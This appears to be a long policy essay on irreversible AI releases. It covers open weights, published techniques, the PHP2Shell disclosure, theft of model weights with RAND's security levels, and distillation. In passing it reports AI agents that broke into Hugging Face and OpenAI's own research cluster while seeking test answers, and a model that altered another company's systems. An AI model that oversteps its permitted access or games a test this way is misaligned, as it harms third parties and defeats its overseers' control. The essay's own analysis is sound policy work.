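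Commey treats the time each group takes to find an adequate substitute as random, with a constant chance of success at any moment. If a group succeeds at a rate of λ per year, the share still without a substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). His illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, about 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publishing it immediately would therefore add more to the defenders' capability at the one-year point than to the attackers'.

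This doesn't show that the developer should publish. Less capable attackers may have almost no other way to get such a model, so they would gain nearly the full benefit of a release. Commey also counts the permanence of publication as a separate disadvantage. He compares four policies: controlled access, a head start for selected defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Each is best under some assumptions, and the results depend strongly on the ranges he chooses for his inputs. His model is most useful for identifying what a developer would have to find out, such as how quickly defenders could put a new AI model to work.

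Developers can reduce the drawbacks of delay. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends weighing what each evaluation would reveal against its burden, and starting with cheap methods such as multiple-choice tests. A model that does badly on these may not need a longer study. The paper treats open availability as one early sign of risk that can help evaluators choose a test when they have no better estimate. A developer can also offer a hosted version while it tests the weights, which gives many users the benefits sooner. That wouldn't help a hospital that can't send patient data to an outside company.

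Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones in the United States and cede leadership in open models to other countries. This concern is a stronger objection to a broad legal testing requirement than to one company's decision to spend another month testing its most capable model.

Finally, the harm might have happened anyway. Suppose another developer will publish an equally dangerous model six months later. The original release is responsible for only about six months of additional exposure, so a test that stops it prevents 12 units of harm instead of 48. This is the idea behind marginal risk, which was central to Thinking Machines' decision to publish Inkling. The company concluded that its models were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This reasoning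 depends on a sound comparison, since an attacker may not be able to substitute a model that is slightly less capable or much harder to use.

### Harm from closed models

Closed models cause harm too, and some reach far more people than most open ones. Microsoft's open letter argues that closed models are "not inherently safe", because attackers can breach them, users can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open weight risk stance*, AI companies' usage data include attempts to misuse closed models for cyber and biological attacks.

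MacCarthy describes a cybersecurity test of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 in which an outside testing company's mistake gave the model internet access, and the model altered another company's internal systems. Meta made the model publicly available through an API on 9 July 2026 and disclosed the breach on 5 August. The ability to withdraw a hosted model is less reassuring if the public learns about a serious problem only weeks after launch.

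The exposure-window model supports part of this objection. If a hosted service caused 20 times as much harm per month as in the example, perhaps because it had far more users, the test would prevent 20 units of harm, just enough to offset the delay. The same would be true if the provider took ten months to notice and stop the misuse. Popular or poorly monitored hosted models may therefore need much heavier testing than they get. But this doesn't weaken the case for testing public weights, where the test still prevents 48 units.

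MacCarthy cites the incidents with closed models to argue that government reviews should include open ones. The Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently exempts open-weight models, and Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. He thinks it makes no sense for this business decision to exempt the newer model from the testing that its closed predecessor would face.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between treating open models the same as closed ones and treating them more strictly. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, he called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He acknowledged that developers can't withdraw released weights and that open models may carry a higher risk, but he thinks this risk should be established by testing and not assumed in advance. Anthropic sells access to closed models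 and could gain from rules that slow its open competitors, though Amodei denies that this is his aim and opposes a ban on open weights.

His proposal is compatible with a stricter standard for publication. Tests can help show how dangerous a model is and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. Developers know before running any test that they won't be able to recall published weights. A government could require the same tests for every highly capable model and still demand a wider safety margin from those released for download.

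## Published techniques and announced capabilities

An AI developer that keeps its model's weights private can still make an irreversible release by publishing its training method or announcing that the model can do something no earlier model could. Rivals and attackers can learn from both, and deleting the paper or announcement won't undo that. The argument for testing before an irreversible release seems to apply here too, but it is harder to act on. A technique has no fixed set of abilities to measure, and it is difficult to warn defenders about a danger without also informing attackers.

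### Four kinds of information hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the usual vocabulary in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes six forms that the information can take, and four of them are useful for thinking about AI. The definitions are his, while the AI examples are applications of them:

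- Data hazard: specific data create the risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The weights of a dangerous model are an AI example.
- Idea hazard: a general idea creates the risk even without the details. A paper that explains a new way of training models may be all that a competent developer needs.
- Attention hazard: someone draws attention to a potent idea, which can add to the risk even if the idea is already public. A company that warns about its model's skill at one kind of attack also tells attackers which kind to try.
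- Template hazard: a person or organisation sets an example that others copy. If a successful developer publishes powerful models untested and suffers no consequences, its competitors may do the same.

A researcher can avoid one of these hazards and still create another. For example, someone who withholds the data may still reveal the idea, and Bostrom points out that merely showing that something is possible, as the first nuclear bomb did, makes others more likely to try it. Secrecy can also backfire, since an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom doesn't estimate how common these harms are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, so his categories can't settle whether to publish something. They are more useful for working out what a partial publication still reveals.

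### GPT-2 and the toxic-molecule experiment

OpenAI made the best-known attempt at partial publication in AI. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) lists the misuses that worried the company, including fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released a version with 355 million weights in May, followed by versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion. The four releases took nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021).

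Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built and published their own version of GPT-2 before OpenAI had released the largest one. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), they wanted to show that partial publication was futile because a malicious group could easily do the same. Other teams were building similar models. Researchers at the University of Washington designed one, Grover, specifically to generate fake news, so that they could study the threat and develop ways to detect such text. At first they sent the weights of the larger versions only to researchers who asked by email, but they published them several months later.

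OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse over those months. The delay may have worked, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, and the record doesn't show which. The students showed that a small team could get round the restriction, but most people who might misuse a model can't train one. By publishing their copy, the students made it available to people who couldn't have built it.

In 2022 Urbina and colleagues, who worked in drug discovery, reported that they could easily redirect a model built to design medicines toward toxic molecules. In under six hours it proposed tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical-warfare agents and new structures that it predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers published the finding as a warning and left out the operational details. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of AI in cancer drug design, stresses that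 nobody made or tested the molecules. The experiment therefore did not show whether the new molecules were as toxic as predicted.

In Bostrom's terms, Urbina and colleagues withheld the data and published the idea. An attacker who read the paper still had to rebuild the system, choose a molecule and make it, which requires materials and laboratory skill. Drug-discovery companies learned that their ordinary tools could be misused, which many may not have considered before. Publishing the idea seems reasonable on these facts, but the decision relied on the chemistry being difficult. Someone who publishes a similar warning about software can't count on attackers needing a laboratory.

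### DeepSeek's method and the Mythos announcement

DeepSeek withheld much less when, on 20 January 2025, it published both the weights of R1 and a paper explaining how it had taught the model to reason. The central idea was to give a model problems with checkable answers, for instance in mathematics and programming, and reward it for getting them right, a kind of trial-and-error training called reinforcement learning. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned this way without first studying worked examples. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's accuracy on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

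Within days of R1's release, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his colleagues reproduced the basic effect for about $30 in a small model that learned to solve number puzzles. Before the end of January, Hugging Face started a project to rebuild the training code and data that DeepSeek hadn't published. These early copies were far weaker than R1, since a small model that solves one kind of puzzle isn't a general reasoning system. A full reproduction still required a strong starting model and a lot of computing power, but other developers had both and no longer had to discover the method themselves.

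The effect of DeepSeek's R1 paper is uncertain. In September 2024 OpenAI had released o1, a model it had trained to reason through reinforcement learning. OpenAI kept the details secret, but every competitor learned from the release that the approach worked. The Chinese company Moonshot published a similar method in the same week as DeepSeek, so the idea would probably have spread in 2025 anyway. Many developers also took a shortcut by training smaller models on R1's outputs, which is called distillation.

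Tests of R1 before its release, which later became a subject of dispute, could have measured R1's own capabilities but not what other developers would eventually achieve by applying its method to stronger models. Even if DeepSeek had withdrawn the weights the day after release and recovered every copy, the method would still have been public.

A developer can spread useful knowledge without describing a method. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. According to Thinking Machines' summary of the announcement, the model had also written working attacks without human guidance. Restricting access kept Mythos itself away from most attackers, but anyone could learn from the announcement that a language model could do this work, and that it might be worth trying with whatever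 model they had.

The announcement had defensive value for the same reason. Software maintainers learned to expect many more reports of flaws, and some got to use the model. The PHP Foundation, which supports the programming language PHP, used Mythos to scan PHP's code in 2026. Other developers were already working on similar abilities, so it is hard to say how much the announcement sped them up. OpenAI had its own restricted cybersecurity models by the autumn, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026).

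Bostrom notes that in military research, secrets may leak faster when one side is far ahead, so a leader that continues its research may mostly speed up everyone's progress without lengthening its lead. If AI works the same way, a company that announces a large advance early could shorten the frontier lag, the time until open-weight models have the same ability. This is speculative, and a company that said nothing would leave defenders unprepared.

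### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Security researchers have a standard way of managing dangerous knowledge, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers, and everyone involved agrees to an embargo, keeping the flaw secret until the maintainers have a fix ready. The details then become public. The process depends heavily on trust. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) explains that GitHub's private reporting tool has no field for the disclosure date, so the maintainer and the reporter have to agree on the timing themselves.

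In 2026 the PHP project had to fix flaws affecting a language that about 70% of websites use. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in. A researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz followed on 24 August, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The repair changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code (Pearlman, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). The people involved kept the flaws secret for about ten weeks while they arranged for the largest web hosts to get the fixes early.

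The embargo began to fail on 20 October, when a forum user posted the flaws' official identifiers and wrongly claimed that they had the maximum severity score. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the PHP team had scheduled the fixes for the following afternoon, though the PHP Foundation's account implies that the original target was a day later. The user had not known about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its own attack working. On the morning of 21 October the software supplier Chainguard released packages containing the fix, about six hours before everyone else.

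Each leak gave attackers something different. The identifiers contained no technical detail, but they drew attention to PHP. The video showed that a working attack existed. Chainguard's packages were the most informative, because attackers could work out the flaw from the fix, as with Firefox. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified releasing early. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't withstand scrutiny and that releasing early was the wrong decision.

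Some attackers seem to have known about the flaws before the fixes came out. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the release. Several security companies also saw attempts before then, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026). These reports cast some doubt on OpenAI's statement, quoted in Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026), that advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did. Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) suggests that a few highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

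Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The mass attacks that many people expected didn't follow. Whittaker credits much of this to coordinated disclosure, but also thinks defenders were lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The lack of mass attacks isn't enough to settle this, because the precautions may have prevented them.

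In November, PHP patched seven more critical flaws, including one that remained because the original PHP2Shell fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

The episode also suggests a limit to what Anthropic achieved by restricting Mythos. Pearlman reports that Calif said it had used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. Krazit describes the OpenAI programme behind the audit as a way for open-source projects to use restricted models, which doesn't quite fit Calif's account. If Calif is right, then four months after Anthropic announced Mythos, people could find one of the year's most serious flaws without it.

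### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe, then at Oxford, offer a way to judge whether publishing dangerous knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. They wrote in response to the argument over GPT-2, in which both sides had drawn comparisons with computer security. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Gokaslan replied that software flaws are often kept secret for only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several months. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the comparison with computer security was sound.

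How much a publication helps attackers depends mainly on whether they could have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it themselves. A state laboratory may already have the knowledge, while an ordinary criminal may not understand the paper. Who gains also depends on what is published. A scientific insight mostly helps experts, ready-made code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help people who couldn't afford the training.

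For defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same two questions, and also how many people will work on a solution once they know about the problem, whether a good solution exists, and how much it would cost to get it to everyone who needs it. Publication is most likely to improve security when attackers would have found the knowledge anyway and defenders can quickly use it to protect themselves.

Software flaws often meet these conditions. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Biology is much less favourable to defenders. A paper that helps someone make a dangerous virus may give them nothing useful to do, because vaccines can be very hard to develop. Scientists still have none for HIV after decades of work. Even when a vaccine exists, people have to manufacture it, distribute it and persuade others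 to take it. Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case, because a design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect people from a nuclear explosion.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI was often closer to the cases where weaknesses are hard to fix. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only effects on security, so a paper could reduce security and still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

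Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They recommended that researchers ask instead which decision the whole field should adopt. This usefully corrects the GPT-2 students' argument, because if every group publishes in the belief that others will, their own decisions make that belief true. The advice is less helpful to a developer that has no influence over its rivals.

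By 2026 AI had become much better at attacking software itself. Patches work best on software, but PHP2Shell still took ten weeks to fix, and the fix was incomplete. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, a security engineer at the PHP Foundation, discussed how PHP fixes also take longer to reach servers than updates take to reach browsers. That delay gives attackers more time to use what they learn from the fix.

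### Controls on biological data

Biologists have begun to adapt coordinated disclosure to their field. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, showed that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders often missed them. Before publishing, they told the suppliers and software makers and spent months helping them improve the screening. The improved software caught most of the redesigned proteins but not all. They also arranged for an independent body, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, to decide which researchers may access the sensitive data and code.

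This worked partly because software could fix the problem and only a limited number of companies had to install the fix. A discovery about how to make a virus spread more easily would have neither advantage. For such discoveries, some researchers want to control the data before anyone trains a model on it. In *Science* in February 2026, the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu and colleagues proposed graded "biosecurity data levels", modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most biological data would stay open. The strictest rules would cover a small amount of data that could teach a model how genetic changes make a virus more dangerous.

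The proposed controls on new data address a weakness in what model developers can do by themselves. Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA published in 2025, was trained without sequences from viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. But many of those sequences are in public databases, so others can fine-tune the model on them. Controls on new data could make this harder, but they would do little about data that scientists have already published. They would also have to cover many countries and laboratories to be effective, and they would burden researchers who need the same data to develop vaccines.

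AI research has no practice as settled as the one in software or the new one in biology. A researcher who finds a general way to remove models' safeguards can warn the companies that host closed models, but an embargo would do little for open-weight models, since nobody can repair the copies already downloaded.

### What testing before publication could mean

A technique is harder to test than a model. Researchers could apply it to several existing models and measure how much their dangerous capabilities change. This would work fairly well for a method of removing safeguards, because the effect is immediate. They would learn much less about a general training method like R1's, because its importance depends on models that don't exist yet.

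Researchers could also test the paper itself by giving an outside team only the draft and asking it to reproduce the result while recording its time and costs. If a couple of students succeed in a few weeks, withholding the code won't delay a serious attacker for long. If a skilled team fails, the missing details probably offer some protection, although an attacker might be more patient. The researchers could then repeat the test with the code to see how much easier it makes the task. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend this general kind of comparison, between publishing only the insights and also publishing detailed results, code, data, trained models or easy-to-use tools.

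Third, the researchers could find out before publishing whether anyone can fix the problem, how long that would take and who needs advance warning. Wittmann and colleagues did this when they worked with DNA suppliers. For many AI techniques, this may be the most informative check, because the danger depends as much on the available defences as on the technique.

It is less clear who should do the work. Researchers know their own results best but want to publish them, and a company may want to announce an impressive ability before a competitor does. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, could choose who gets early access to a model. People given access would then have less reason to fear losing it if they reported something unflattering. A similar board could review techniques, but each reviewer is another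 person who could leak the result. PHP's experience suggests how such a board could fail. Its security team made decisions by consensus, struggled to choose between imperfect fixes, and repeatedly stopped and restarted work on the flaw over many months. The PHP Foundation called this delay "a structural failure".

### The costs of secrecy

That delay began in 2024, when the security company Quarkslab audited PHP's core. Mihail Kirov, one of the auditors, describes it in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*. The team found two problems in the part of PHP where PHP2Shell later emerged. In the published report, the pages for both problems contained only a note promising details after the fixes. One problem received an official identifier, but it was still unpublished when PHP2Shell became public two years later. Web hosts and security teams had nothing to examine or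 ask about.

Kirov, who now works for a company that sells security services, thinks the silence was survivable in 2024 but wouldn't be now. In 2026 three teams independently turned the same weakness into a working attack within six weeks. He doesn't blame the maintainers, who believed nobody could exploit the problem. His own team had treated it as a way to crash a server, partly because they tested only one of the two common setups, and that one hid the more serious damage. An outsider with the full report might have tested the other setup, but might also have been an attacker. Since no fix was ready, publishing in 2024 would not clearly have been better.

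Withholding a method also harms science, because other researchers can't check the result and may waste months rediscovering how to get it. Shevlane and Dafoe add that open publication lets outsiders see what AI companies are working on, which helps hold them to account. A company could easily describe a commercial secret as a safety measure, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference.

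Secrecy also depends on a small group having enough time and skill to solve the problem alone. The PHP security team had few people who knew the relevant code well. Between July and October 2026 it also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, as AI made it easier to look for flaws. Ordinary embargoes limit the harm of secrecy by setting a date when everyone learns the details. The blank pages in the 2024 report had no such date, only a promise to publish them after a fix, which took two years.

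## Theft and leaks of closed model weights

A provider can withdraw a hosted model only while nobody else has a copy of its weights. If someone steals or leaks them, shutting down the service does not affect the copy. The model is then as hard to recall as one the developer published, and the developer may not know that anyone has it.

Model weights are an attractive target because stealing them avoids the expense of training, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. A thief pays only to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, meaning the structure of its calculations, but this is harder to keep secret than the weights and may be possible to infer from them.

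### How weights leave a developer's control

Weights can escape in four main ways:

- Outside theft: a criminal group or foreign intelligence service breaks into the developer's systems and copies the weights.
- Insider theft: an employee or contractor with legitimate access takes a copy.
- Leak by a recipient: the developer gives the weights to a researcher or customer on condition that they stay private, and someone there passes them on.
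- Accidental exposure: the developer makes the files available by mistake. Microsoft came close to this with WizardLM-2, which its researchers published before running a required test.

A developer can make theft by outsiders harder with better computer security, and theft by insiders harder by letting fewer people handle the weights. It has much less control over recipients of the weights, because each one has its own staff and security.

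### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that they had to request access and accept a noncommercial licence, and CyberScoop reports that Meta said it would approve requests case by case. About a week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the models on the message board 4chan. One person proposed adding the link to Meta's own GitHub page. Users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests.

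In June 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the leak. They argued that Meta should have expected LLaMA to spread widely, given the release's few protections, and asked how the company had assessed the risks beforehand. It is reasonable to expect the same foresight for any gated download with many recipients. If one of them is likely to pass on the files, the developer should test the model as if it were publishing the weights. Meta published the weights of later Llama models.

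The second leak was of a model from the French company Mistral AI, which appeared on 4chan in January 2024 under the name Miqu. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a watermarked copy, according to VentureBeat. It was an old model that Mistral had made from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers. The Decoder reports that it still matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, in most early tests by users. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 scored higher.

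RAND cites these two cases as at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. Both companies had already given the files to outsiders, so neither case seems to have required a break-in.

### Incidents that fell short of weight theft

There seems to be no confirmed public case of an intruder or employee stealing the weights of a leading closed model. Several known incidents involved something less valuable, such as use of a restricted service or knowledge of a company's methods.

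The clearest example is the unauthorized access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. A small group from a private Discord channel gained access in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced its programme for selected users, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the group had used Mythos continuously since then and still had access, though it had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Because the group was using Mythos on computers that Anthropic or its contractor controlled, Anthropic could end the access once it knew about it. It could not have done so if the group had copied the weights.

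Other incidents put techniques at risk. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions. CryptoSlate, summarising a New York Times report, says that the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the company had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) adds that meetings in the room often covered unpublished research and the company's technical progress. If the allegation is true, the recorder could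 have captured knowledge that, like R1's training method, a company can't take back.

A company's own AI models can also be a threat from inside. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they also attacked OpenAI and gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets (things like passwords and access keys). This second round of attacks on OpenAI's own network lasted from 13 to 19 July before the company's monitoring raised an alarm. The agents were mostly looking for answers to a test, but a human thief could do a lot with that much access and time.

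Afterwards, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted the company as saying it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model from research access. This successful recall depended on the weights still being inside the company.

The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. RAND notes that advanced intrusions usually go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A thief who wants to use a model privately also has no reason to publish it.

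### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others, and identified 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Four of the categories are familiar from ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing login credentials, defeating access controls, and bypassing them. The other five are exploiting weaknesses specific to AI (including distillation), gaining hard-to-get access to data or networks, entering sites physically, attacking through suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people. Strong protection in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another, so a company with excellent software security could still lose its weights to an employee who takes a bribe.

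RAND then defined five security levels based on which attackers a system at each level could probably stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic access controls and staff training |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy monitored |
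| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying the weights difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network and protection equivalent to that for top-secret material |

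The step from SL2 to SL3 matters because SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. SL5 was not achievable in 2024. RAND expected that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies and that some of the work could take years. The main difficulty is that a company has to serve a commercial model to customers over the internet, so it can't keep all the weights offline.

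The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some wanted to give at most a few dozen people authorised access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. The levels are therefore best understood as informed estimates, since nobody has tested them against real state attacks on AI companies.

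### How secure developers are in 2026

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was creating more isolated environments for its models, restricting internet access and tightening access to weights. These measures are sensible, but outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's description which of RAND's categories of attacker it could now stop.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends RAND's framework to training methods and other technical know-how. Such knowledge is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and some of it can leak in a short conversation. RAND thinks most leading developers might already have the protections it recommends at the lower levels, since these are close to normal industry practice. This judgement does not cover the higher levels.

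The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, a newsletter from August 2026, argues that making computer security good enough to contain AI models robustly will probably take years, and that AI capabilities are advancing much faster. The argument is about models breaking out, but many of the same weaknesses could help a thief get in. Specialists are still working out what the highest security level, SL5, should require in practice, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is only a first revision. A developer would be unwise to assume that it could keep its weights from a leading state that made stealing them a priority.

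### Testing before internal use

If someone can steal a model before its launch, tests timed for the launch may come too late. RAND lists five settings where a developer must protect weights, and three of them (training, research and internal deployment) can come before public release. The weights may spend months in these settings while more and more employees and programs use them. This suggests a developer should know roughly how dangerous a model is before giving staff wide access to it.

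OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the Hugging Face attack, so a rule that required testing only before release would not have covered it. Two members of the US Congress have proposed a law, the Frontier Act, that would let the government suspend the internal use of a model, as well as its development or deployment, if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

Developers also need test results to decide how much security a model needs. RAND doesn't specify which models should have which of its security levels. It suggests matching security to each model's assessed risk, or applying strong measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed. A developer could follow this advice by running quick tests during training and fuller ones before wide internal use. It would have to repeat the tests as the model improved.

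The risk of theft can make testing a hosted model much more valuable. In the invented example used earlier, a hosted model had an exposure window of half a month and public weights had one of 24 months. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone steals the hosted model's weights, and that a stolen copy does as much harm per month as a public one. The average exposure window becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 24, or 2.85 months. A test that catches 40% of dangers would then prevent 5.7 units of harm, up from 1 without theft, provided the developer fixes or deletes the model before the theft.

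That still wouldn't justify a delay that loses 20 units of benefit, which would require about a 40% chance of theft. But early testing can lose much less benefit than this if it happens during training and doesn't delay the launch. The assumption about harm is also debatable. A thief who keeps the model private may do less damage than the many people who could misuse public weights, though a group able to steal weights is probably better than most at using them.

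Early testing can cause the kind of incident it is meant to help prevent. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation for which OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. A developer therefore needs good containment before it tests a model for dangerous capabilities.

Tests before internal use will also miss things. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. During limited internal use, it failed in new ways that existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring and restored limited access. If the company had insisted on finding every problem before anyone used the model, it might never have found these. A more practical approach is to treat internal use as another staged release, starting with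 a few people in a well-protected setting.

### Whether better security would be cheaper

A developer worried about theft could spend money on security instead of more tests. In the example above, halving the chance of theft from 10% to 5% would reduce the average exposure window to about 1.7 months and prevent about 5.9 units of harm, slightly more than the test would. Security also protects against dangers that no test has found, and companies already have a commercial reason to pay for it because the weights are a very expensive product.

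This is a good argument for fixing basic security first, especially at a company that has not yet dealt with insider threats. The argument is weaker at the higher security levels, where RAND expects costs to rise steeply and security measures to slow researchers down. Few companies would accept both for every model, so they need a way to identify the models that justify them. Security also does little to stop the next recipient from leaking a model, unless the developer stops handing out the weights.

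Test results are also useful after a theft. If the developer knows what the stolen model can do, it can tell the government and potential victims what to prepare for. Otherwise, it would have to start testing while the thief was already using the model.

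## Copying a closed model through its outputs

A competitor can acquire some of a closed model's abilities without access to its weights. It sends the model many requests, saves the answers and trains its own model on them. This is called distillation, and it works through the same hosted service that ordinary customers use. American developers accuse Chinese companies of doing it on a huge scale. If they are right, some of a hosted model's abilities can remain available in models that other companies have published, even after the provider withdraws the original.

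### How distillation works

The model that supplies the answers is called the teacher, and the one that learns from them is the student. The student is usually already a capable language model. Its developer chooses tasks the student should do better, such as programming problems, sends them to the teacher and saves the replies. The developer then discards the bad replies and fine-tunes the student on the rest, which makes it more likely to give the teacher's answer to the same request. Many developers then continue with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

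The most useful output is often the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before its final answer. It gives the student model the steps that led to the answer to a hard problem, as well as the answer itself. Providers of closed models therefore tend to hide their traces or show only summaries. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, OpenAI trained student models on programming and defensive security work and found that those trained on exact traces did better than those trained on summaries.

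A teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A developer can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the student improves through its own attempts without having to imitate the teacher's answers.

Distillation is a normal and lawful way for a company to make smaller, cheaper versions of its own models, as Anthropic acknowledges. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission, which breaches the provider's terms of service. Anthropic also alleges fraud, including fake accounts and stolen payment cards. Lichtenberg (2026) describes a years-long debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

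### What the copy gains and lacks

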